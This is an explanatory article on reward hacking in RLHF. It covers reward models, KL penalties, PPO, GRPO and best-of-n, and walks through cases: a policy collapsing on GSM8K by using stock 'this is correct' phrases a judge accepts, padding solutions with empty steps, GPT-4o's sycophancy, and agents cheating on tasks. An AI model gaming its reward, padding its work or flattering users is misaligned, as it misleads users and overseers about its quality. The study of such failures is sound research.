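# Reward hacking in RLHF: why reward can rise while accuracy falls, and how to reproduce it on purpose

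## How RLHF trains a model against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. People can't judge every answer that a training run produces, so the score serves as an estimate of what they would think.

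Reward hacking happens when the language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors rather than by answering better. In the clearest cases, the score rises throughout the run while accuracy, measured separately, falls. Researchers have run into this by accident, but they also produce it deliberately, because a flaw they put into the reward themselves is much easier to study than one they have to find.

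### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives essentially the same stages. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, which is the language model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. A frozen copy, called the reference model, preserves this starting point.

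The contractors next ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs with one preferred answer in each. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so the preferences the reward model had to predict were already somewhat inconsistent.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that outputs words, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. The quantity to minimise for each pair is

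loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1, σ gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the chance drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. With the right order and a gap of 3, the loss is only 0.05, so there is little left to gain from pushing the scores further apart.

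Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. Raw rewards from two different reward models can't be compared directly because they have no common scale.

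In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other at a similar rate, so many of the errors probably come from noise in the labels. Systematic errors are more worrying. The loss doesn't account for why people preferred an answer, so if preferred answers tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

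### Training the policy on the score

In the last stage the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person takes part. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here carried no human labels at all. The score now serves as the proxy reward, the number that the policy actually trains to raise. The full objective is

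average of r(prompt, answer) − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The first term is the mean proxy reward over the policy's own answers. The second penalizes drift from the reference model by subtracting the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient λ (most papers write β). The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over many answers written by the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. At λ = 0.1, an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points of reward.

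Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce overoptimisation of the reward model, but it penalises a nat of drift towards better answers exactly as much as a nat of drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple exact formula, which helps to explain why training steers the policy towards the reward model's errors. Some runs leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), an open system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, drops it on the grounds that learning to reason at length takes a model far from its starting point anyway.

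Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is one of two algorithms that recur in this work. It estimates an advantage, which is how much better an answer turns out than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, a separate network that trains alongside the policy and is often about as large. PPO then raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It limits each round of updates by clipping the objective. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction, often 20%, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. *DAPO* shows how this affects rare tokens. With a 20% limit, raising a token's probability from 0.01 improves the objective only up to 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Behaviour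 that starts out rare therefore needs many rounds to become common.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and measures each against the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers to an arithmetic question get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four score 1, or all four score 0, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the policy update for that prompt. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this gets worse as training goes on, because there are more prompts for which every answer gets the top score.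 *DAPO* addresses this by sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards.

Anyone trying to provoke reward hacking needs the model to produce the exploit at least occasionally, because GRPO can't reinforce an exploit that appears in none of the answers in a group, however high its reward would have been.

A learned reward model has almost the opposite problem. Its scores are decimals that rarely tie, and dividing by the standard deviation stretches small gaps between them. A group that scores 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 gets exactly the same advantages as one that scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. If those gaps of 0.01 reflect only the reward model's quirks, the policy still trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

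### Best-of-n

It is possible to push on a proxy reward without training anything. Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The larger n is, the harder the selection, and there is a standard formula for how far it moves the distribution of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives only 5.91, because it grows logarithmically with n. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, RL in settings such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach that point.

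*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one. Paragraph-long answers usually meet that condition, but multiple-choice letters do not, and reporting the formula's 5.91 nats for best-of-1,000 on yes-or-no questions would be badly wrong.

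A best-of-n policy and an RL policy at the same KL divergence may have exploited the reward model to quite different degrees. OpenAI found that best-of-n improves more than RL at small KL divergences, and Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, adds that PPO generally uses far more KL.

### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and overfitting

To find out whether higher scores mean better answers, an experimenter needs a true measure, which is an independent measure of what the designer wants that is not used in the training signal. One example is exact-match accuracy on questions with known answers. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching gain on the true measure and sometimes with a loss. Overoptimisation is training against a proxy past the point where the true measure peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked the true measure's rise and fall in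 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Usage is looser than this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists overoptimisation among the synonyms and near relations of reward hacking, and also cites a stricter formal definition that requires true performance to fall. The two terms are worth separating because reward hacking is a mechanism, while overoptimisation describes the shape of a curve. A policy can pad its answers to raise its reward-model score from the first step while its accuracy still improves for unrelated reasons. Accuracy can also drop without any exploit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, reports that RLHF on an unfiltered set of prompts noticeably damaged coding ability, and a drop like that may come from the choice of prompts rather than an error in the reward.

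People easily confuse overoptimisation with overfitting, a different failure, because both show one line rising while another falls. In overfitting, the two lines track the same metric on different data, with accuracy rising on the training examples and falling on the test examples. Overoptimisation involves two metrics. Lambert stresses in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, on new prompts as well as old ones, while moving away from what people wanted. The usual check against overfitting therefore doesn't help, because the same reward model will give the policy rising scores on fresh prompts throughout the decline.

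The general principle is Goodhart's law, from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The best-known example of reward hacking in RL predates RLHF for chatbots. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. The problem was the choice of reward rather than overfitting, since the boat scored well on the same game it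 had trained on.

### Judges and rules in place of a reward model

The game's scoring was a fixed rule that didn't involve human preferences, as is the reward in many experiments on language models. Learned reward models are still used. *Rufus-Air* trains against a publicly available one and adds a penalty for overlong answers. But for tasks whose answers no program can check, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language-model judge that grades answers against a written list of criteria as a standard source of reward. When a program can check the answers, developers often prefer to use one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) chose automatic checks to avoid training a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the signal.

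Results from these set-ups carry over to RLHF because the training algorithm receives only a number. Lambert notes that a checking function can replace the reward model without changing the RL algorithms. Reward hacking requires only that some answers score higher than they deserve and that the policy sometimes produces one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as optimisation that accumulates in the bias. The same formula applies to a reward model that gives too much reward for length, or a hand-written rule that gives a point for a particular phrase.

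The source of the reward determines where its errors lie. A reward model learns its labellers' tastes, and a judge has its own blind spots. A rule can check one thing exactly, but it doesn't measure anything else. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and −1 otherwise, so as long as the checker works, reward and final-answer accuracy rise and fall together on the training problems. Reward can still rise without better reasoning, because a lucky guess earns the same +1 as a sound derivation.

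## Training runs in which reward rose and accuracy fell

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to reason. An appendix includes a plot in which the score from a learned reward model rises while the policy gets worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

The reward came from a model of helpfulness. To build it, DeepSeek used its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers to questions that didn't call for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to score long answers higher. The reward model learned an AI judge's preferences, since no person ranked these pairs.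 During training, the reward model scored only the final reply, not the reasoning before it.

The plot covers about 700 training steps. Its reward axis runs from 3 to 5, and its Codeforces axis, which shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt, runs from 28% to 36%. Accuracy therefore fell by at most about eight percentage points, but a drop that large would be about a fifth of the problems the policy had been able to solve.

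DeepSeek attributes the decline to reward hacking. That may be right, but the plot isn't enough to establish it. The appendix has no sample answers, so readers can't see how the policy earned its higher scores. It also omits the starting model, the strength of the KL penalty, and whether the policy was also rewarded for correct code. More importantly, Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness on everyday questions, so the choice of training prompts could explain the decline, as it could in *Rufus-Air*.

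In DeepSeek's next experiment in the same appendix, a model lost some accuracy without exploiting its reward. DeepSeek's models tended to mix languages in their reasoning, so it added a reward for the share of words in the target language. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this kept the language consistent, as DeepSeek intended, and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores dropped slightly.

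DeepSeek restricted its use of learned reward models because it was worried about reward hacking. For mathematics, code and logic, it relied on rules, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against test cases. It used learned rewards only for general chat, and only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a run of 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone.

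The 400-step limit probably restrained the policy more than the KL penalty did. The KL coefficient was 0.001 in the preceding RL stage, and the final stage mostly kept that stage's settings. With that coefficient, 100 nats of drift lowers the objective by only 0.1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which reset the drift to zero.

### A judge that learned to say yes

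Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report a much larger fall in accuracy in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, on a task where the correctness of an answer is hard to dispute. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

The model judged its own solutions. After it wrote one, Rentschler and Roberts gave it the problem, the solution and its final answer, but not the correct answer, and asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "Yes". A short program measured accuracy by comparing each final answer with the answer key, and this comparison did not affect the reward.

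Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run. Across six trials, it stayed close to the accuracy of a second policy trained on the answer key. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. They plotted moving averages, so the actual drop was, if anything, more sudden than it looks on the curve. Someone who had stopped after the short run could reasonably have concluded that the method worked.

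By then the solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some repeated the final answer excessively, and others used empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts think the policy was exploiting acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

Accuracy also peaked and then declined under two judges with frozen weights, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, so training the judge alongside the policy can't fully explain the judge's failure. Early in the runs, the choice of judge had affected accuracy less than the choice of policy, so good early results are a poor guide to which judges will remain reliable later.

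Accuracy also collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from four judges, the policy itself and three frozen models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). Averaging made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still fell because the policy found templates that most of the judges accepted. Averaging cancels errors only where the judges disagree, and language models trained on similar text probably share many errors.

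Accuracy remained stable throughout the longer run when the judge's prompt included the right answer for 10% of the problems, and slipped only slightly when it included the answer for 1%. Early stopping could also have avoided the collapse, but knowing when to stop requires problems with known answers, and the method was meant for tasks without them. A small number of answers may still be easier to get than a reliable judge.

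Surprisingly, 1% was enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The way the reward is calculated may matter too, although they didn't test this. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% when the judge doesn't have the answer. Because the reward is a logarithm, it rises by only about 0.1 points. A judge that has the answer might give a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of "Yes" and a right one 99%, a gap of 6.9 points. Rentschler and Roberts left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have evened out the two gaps. One problem with a known answer could therefore affect the policy about as much as 70 without one. If this is the reason, the remedy may need more than 1% under standard GRPO.

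### Paying for each step

Adding a reward for correct answers doesn't always protect a policy from reward hacking. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had already seen this fail when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, with PPO on the MATH benchmark. Their policy earned a reward for a correct final answer and further rewards from a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. Such models had proved useful for choosing among finished solutions, and researchers hoped they would also give the policy more detailed feedback in training.

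Instead, the policy ended up less accurate than one trained on final answers alone. Its solutions grew much longer, with many short steps that contributed nothing. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which name a stage of the work without doing it. The process reward model scored these steps at 0.96 to 0.98. Later steps contained only a single word, such as "nothing", or an emoji. The solution scored 146 points in total, and because no step can score more than 1, it must have had well over a hundred steps.

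The process reward model clearly overrated the opening steps, but it gave the later ones only 0.12 to 0.20, a fairly sensible score for an emoji. The later steps still increased the policy's reward because that reward was the sum of the step scores, which could never be negative. If step scores and correct answers had equal weight, eight steps at 0.13 would add more reward than a correct answer. Part of the flaw was therefore in how the scores were combined, and a more accurate process reward model wouldn't have removed it unless it gave useless steps almost exactly zero.

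Gao and colleagues confirmed this without training anything. They padded correct solutions by either adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle. The padded versions received far higher rewards than the originals. This is stronger evidence than diverging reward and accuracy curves, because the original and padded solutions differ only in the padding.

Their two remedies both limit the total reward a solution can get from its steps. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scored 0.13 gets −0.37, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its reward. The other remedy rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the scores cancel out when the rewards are added together, however many steps there are.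 Both made training more stable on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

A reward model that estimated only whether the whole solution was correct did no harm in the same experiments. It didn't help either, probably because the answer key already gave the policy the same information more accurately.

The unlimited sum may also explain why checking every answer failed here while revealing 1% of the answers worked for Rentschler and Roberts. In the MATH experiment, a policy could make up for a wrong answer with padding. On a GSM8K problem where the judge was given the answer, the judge's verdict was the entire reward, so nothing else could offset a wrong answer.

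### Summaries and conversation

Unlike mathematics problems, summaries and conversations have no answer key, so the true measure of quality has to come from people or from something that stands in for them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), well before ChatGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward and human preference diverged on summaries. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths so that some policies stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. People then compared the policies' summaries with ones that humans had written.

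A moderate amount of optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted they would like them more. At the highest levels of optimisation, the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences, and some of the summaries were barely grammatical. Each point on this curve is a separate policy trained under a different penalty, so the curve shows how quality varied with distance from the reference model, but not how quickly a single policy deteriorated during a run.

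Each point on such a curve needs new human judgements, which is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton later used a large reward model in place of the judges. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried another substitute in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One supplied the reward for training, while the other also scored the policy's answers but had no influence on its training.

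The two reward models agreed closely at first. As rewards rose, the second model scored the answers lower than the first, by a widening margin. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Comparing the two scores can expose a policy that exploits quirks found only in the first model, which a test on new prompts with that same model can't do.

However, the check misses any bias that the two halves share. If the people who ranked the answers tended to prefer confident ones, right or wrong, both reward models would learn that preference, and both scores would rise as the policy became more confident. A widening gap also doesn't mean that quality is falling. The second score may still be rising, but more slowly than the first, in which case the first overstates an improvement that may be real.

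### Rewards behind habits in released models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the model fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

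The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

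OpenAI's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding and chat among other things, generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

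The user trial was not fully independent of the reward. OpenAI had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and these ratings were also among the results it looked at in such trials. A policy that gets better at earning a thumbs-up will tend to look good in the trial whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI published no reward curve for this update and no comparison with a version trained without the new thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data. There is also no evidence that accuracy fell. The offline tests suggest that the model could still do mathematics and write code about as well as before, so a test of accuracy alone wouldn't have caught the problem.

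From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. The reward for that personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses. The habit nevertheless spread to other responses through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI shut the personality off in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

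This is a mild case of reward hacking, because a stray use of the word "goblin" does little damage and no drop in test scores revealed it. It resembles an experiment that deliberately rewards a particular word, and it suggests that such an experiment should also check for the word on prompts where the reward never applied.

Some of the newest models rarely cheat once training is over. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's rate is an average over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

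According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A new model therefore doesn't necessarily have a low cheating rate.

These rates also don't measure what happened during training. A finished model could get the same result on Gray Swan's test whether its developer corrected the reward before the policy exploited it or let the policy learn to cheat and then trained the habit away. The difference may matter. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

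### Early gains and sudden falls

Whether accuracy rises before it falls seems to depend on how much the policy can still improve at the task and whether the reward initially favours that improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 30% on GSM8K, and training it with a judge that outputs "Yes" somewhat more often for right answers than for wrong ones was enough to raise its accuracy past 90%. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward was not directly related to programming, so there was little reason to expect an early gain on Codeforces, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports only a decline. Someone who wants to reproduce the full rise and fall should therefore choose a task that the policy can still improve at and a reward that is at least roughly right at first.

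How fast accuracy falls probably depends on how widely the exploit applies. A phrase that insists the answer is correct works equally well on every mathematics problem. Once it gets more reward than careful working does, training pushes the policy to use it everywhere, which would be consistent with the sudden collapse on GSM8K. The loss on Codeforces was smaller, and without sample answers it is impossible to tell whether it came from one exploit or from a general drift away from programming.

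The evidence that the reward caused the fall in accuracy is also much stronger in some cases than in others. Rentschler and Roberts changed the information given to the judge and the collapse no longer occurred, and Gao and colleagues showed directly that padding increased the reward. DeepSeek and OpenAI were training products, and neither published a comparison run that would separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other changes.

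In all of these cases, the fall in accuracy could not be detected from the proxy reward alone. On GSM8K, the reward rose while accuracy improved and kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The six trials that made the method look as good as training on the answer key ended before the collapse began, so a short run without reward hacking is weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on for longer.

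## Why training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model learns from human comparisons of answers written by an earlier policy, usually the reference model. Its scores are most reliable for similar answers. RL then changes the policy, and answers that were rare in those comparisons become common. The reward model still has to score them, though its training data contains few or no examples like them.

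Some of the reward model's scores will be too high and some too low. Training makes underrated answers rarer, so the policy misses some improvements. It also makes overrated answers more common, and the next round of updates then starts from a policy that gives more answers like them. So even if the two errors are equally common at first and the reward model is right on average, it can be wrong about most of what the policy ends up writing.

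Statisticians call this problem distribution shift, where a model is used on data unlike its training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more comparisons of the old policy's answers may not solve it. Their argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human preferences exactly, so reducing its errors on some answers increases them on others. The loss gives most weight to the most frequent answers. Even with unlimited comparisons, training would therefore find the best fit for the old policy's answers, when a different fit would suit the new policy's answers better. A reward model that could match human preferences exactly would, in principle, learn them from enough of the old policy's answers, because a language model gives every answer some probability, however small.

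Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the shift with a small artificial task. An "answer" is a point on a square, the true reward is the height of a hilly surface above it, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. The initial policy picks points around the centre. The reward model ranks pairs of those points accurately, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves away, and the true reward improves and then worsens. They then refitted the reward model to the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to produce. By the third round the policy was close to the best possible, without any new labels. The old comparisons evidently held enough information to improve the policy further, but only once the reward model was fitted mainly to the relevant part of the square.

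The same method also improved language models' summaries of Reddit posts, but this result is weaker evidence for distribution shift. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of summaries that a larger reward model preferred to a reference summary from 63% to 74%. In a separate comparison, about two-thirds of the gain came from measuring KL divergence from a more recent policy, which doesn't change the reward model. The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into about 1.1.

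### How a rare error takes over

With a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. That is only possible if reward − λ × log(policy probability / reference probability) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

policy probability = reference probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z

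where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 55 at λ = 0.25.

An invented example shows what this does to a rare error. Before training, a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.60, and the reward model gives correct answers 1 point. Ordinary wrong answers have probability 0.39 and score 0. The remaining 0.01 is wrong answers that score 3 because they contain a cue, a surface feature that the reward model badly overrates.

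At λ = 0.5, the reference probabilities and rewards give

- correct: 0.60 × e^2 = 4.43
- plain wrong: 0.39 × e^0 = 0.39
- wrong with the cue: 0.01 × e^6 = 4.03

These add up to 8.86. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.501, 0.044 and 0.455, so accuracy is 50% and the mean reward is 0.501 × 1 + 0.455 × 3 = 1.87. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

| λ | Accuracy | Wrong with the cue | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly |
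|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 60% | 1% | 0.63 | 0 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 9% | 1.01 | 0.21 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 46% | 1.87 | 1.55 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% | 2.96 | 4.42 | 0.02% |

At λ = 1 the run looks like a success, with both reward and accuracy up. The cue is already nine times as common as before, but the drop in plain wrong answers, from 39% to 18%, is larger than the rise in answers with the cue. Once few plain wrong answers are left, the cue can spread only by replacing correct ones.

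As λ falls, an answer becomes more probable as long as its reward is above the policy's current average. Correct answers score 1, so accuracy peaks when the mean reward reaches 1, at almost exactly λ = 1. As λ falls further, correct answers score below average, and the same optimisation makes them less probable. GRPO has the same property because it scores each answer relative to its group.

The formula describes the best policy under the objective, but real runs usually stop far short of it. At DeepSeek's KL coefficient of 0.001, a score difference of only 0.01 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. If training had reached that optimum, the policy would have produced almost nothing but the top-scoring answers. In OpenAI's experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. The formula also leaves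 out how the policy first finds the cue, and it treats answers separately, whereas a neural network that learns a trick on one prompt will often use it on others.

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to answers that the reward model can score reliably. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this does not correct the reward itself. In the example, the cue scores 3 at every λ.

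### Why accuracy on the old answers isn't enough

The last column of the table describes a reward model that never changes. When the policy gives one right and one wrong answer, the reward model fails to prefer the right one only if the wrong one has the cue. Before training, 1 wrong answer in 40 has the cue, so the reward model prefers the right answer 97.5% of the time. A developer who had tested it on the reference model's answers would have had good reason to trust it. At λ = 0.5, 91% of wrong answers have the cue, so the same reward model prefers the right answer only 9% of the time.

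Experiments also suggest that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reviews several theoretical guarantees for RLHF that depend on coverage, meaning how well the labelled data represent the answers of the policy that training is meant to reach. A fixed test set can't show that coverage is adequate if the policy will write answers unlike those in the set.

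A perfectly accurate reward model can still be bad to train on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment that compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order. The policy did worse with this perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate ones that separated good and bad answers more clearly. In the tilting formula, dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, which may explain the result. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel uniform scaling of this kind, so the problem may be smaller with GRPO.

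### Why random noise doesn't make quality fall

The simplest model of a flawed reward is truth plus noise, with the noise independent of the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out what quality to expect from an answer with a given proxy reward:

expected truth = mean truth + (proxy − mean truth − mean noise) × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. This assumes that the truth follows a normal distribution. It is exact if the noise does too, and approximate if the noise stays within a narrow range. When the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. This is regressional Goodhart, named after regression to the mean. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the true measure keeps rising. The true measure in OpenAI's experiments eventually fell, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that the noise must break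 these assumptions or that another kind of error was present.

The tilting formula also gives this result. If the reward is truth plus noise, exp(reward/λ) splits into exp(truth/λ) × exp(noise/λ). When truth and noise are independent under the reference model, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. The policy is exactly as good as it would be with a perfect reward at the same λ, but it drifts further from the reference model.

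Suppose instead that the cue in the earlier example appears in 1% of right answers as well as 1% of wrong ones, and adds 3 points either way. At λ = 0.25, the policy would put the cue in nearly every answer and still be right 98.8% of the time, compared with 2% in the original example. The cue is equally rare and equally overrated in both versions, but in the original only wrong answers have it, so the policy has to give up correctness to get the extra points. When right answers can have the cue too, accuracy levels off near 100% even though the policy is plainly exploiting the reward.

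Independent noise can't push quality below its starting level either. A good answer needs a smaller upward error than a bad one to reach any given score, so selecting high scores always favours good answers at least slightly. If accuracy drops below where it started, either the errors favour bad answers or something other than the reward caused the drop, as may have happened with DeepSeek's Codeforces scores.

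A reward model can overrate bad answers that are unlike its training data, because features that predicted quality in that data may no longer do so. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher. Once answers are longer than those in its training data, extra text may make them worse while their scores keep rising. They call this extremal Goodhart, and expect it to be the main cause of the fall in answer quality in their experiments.

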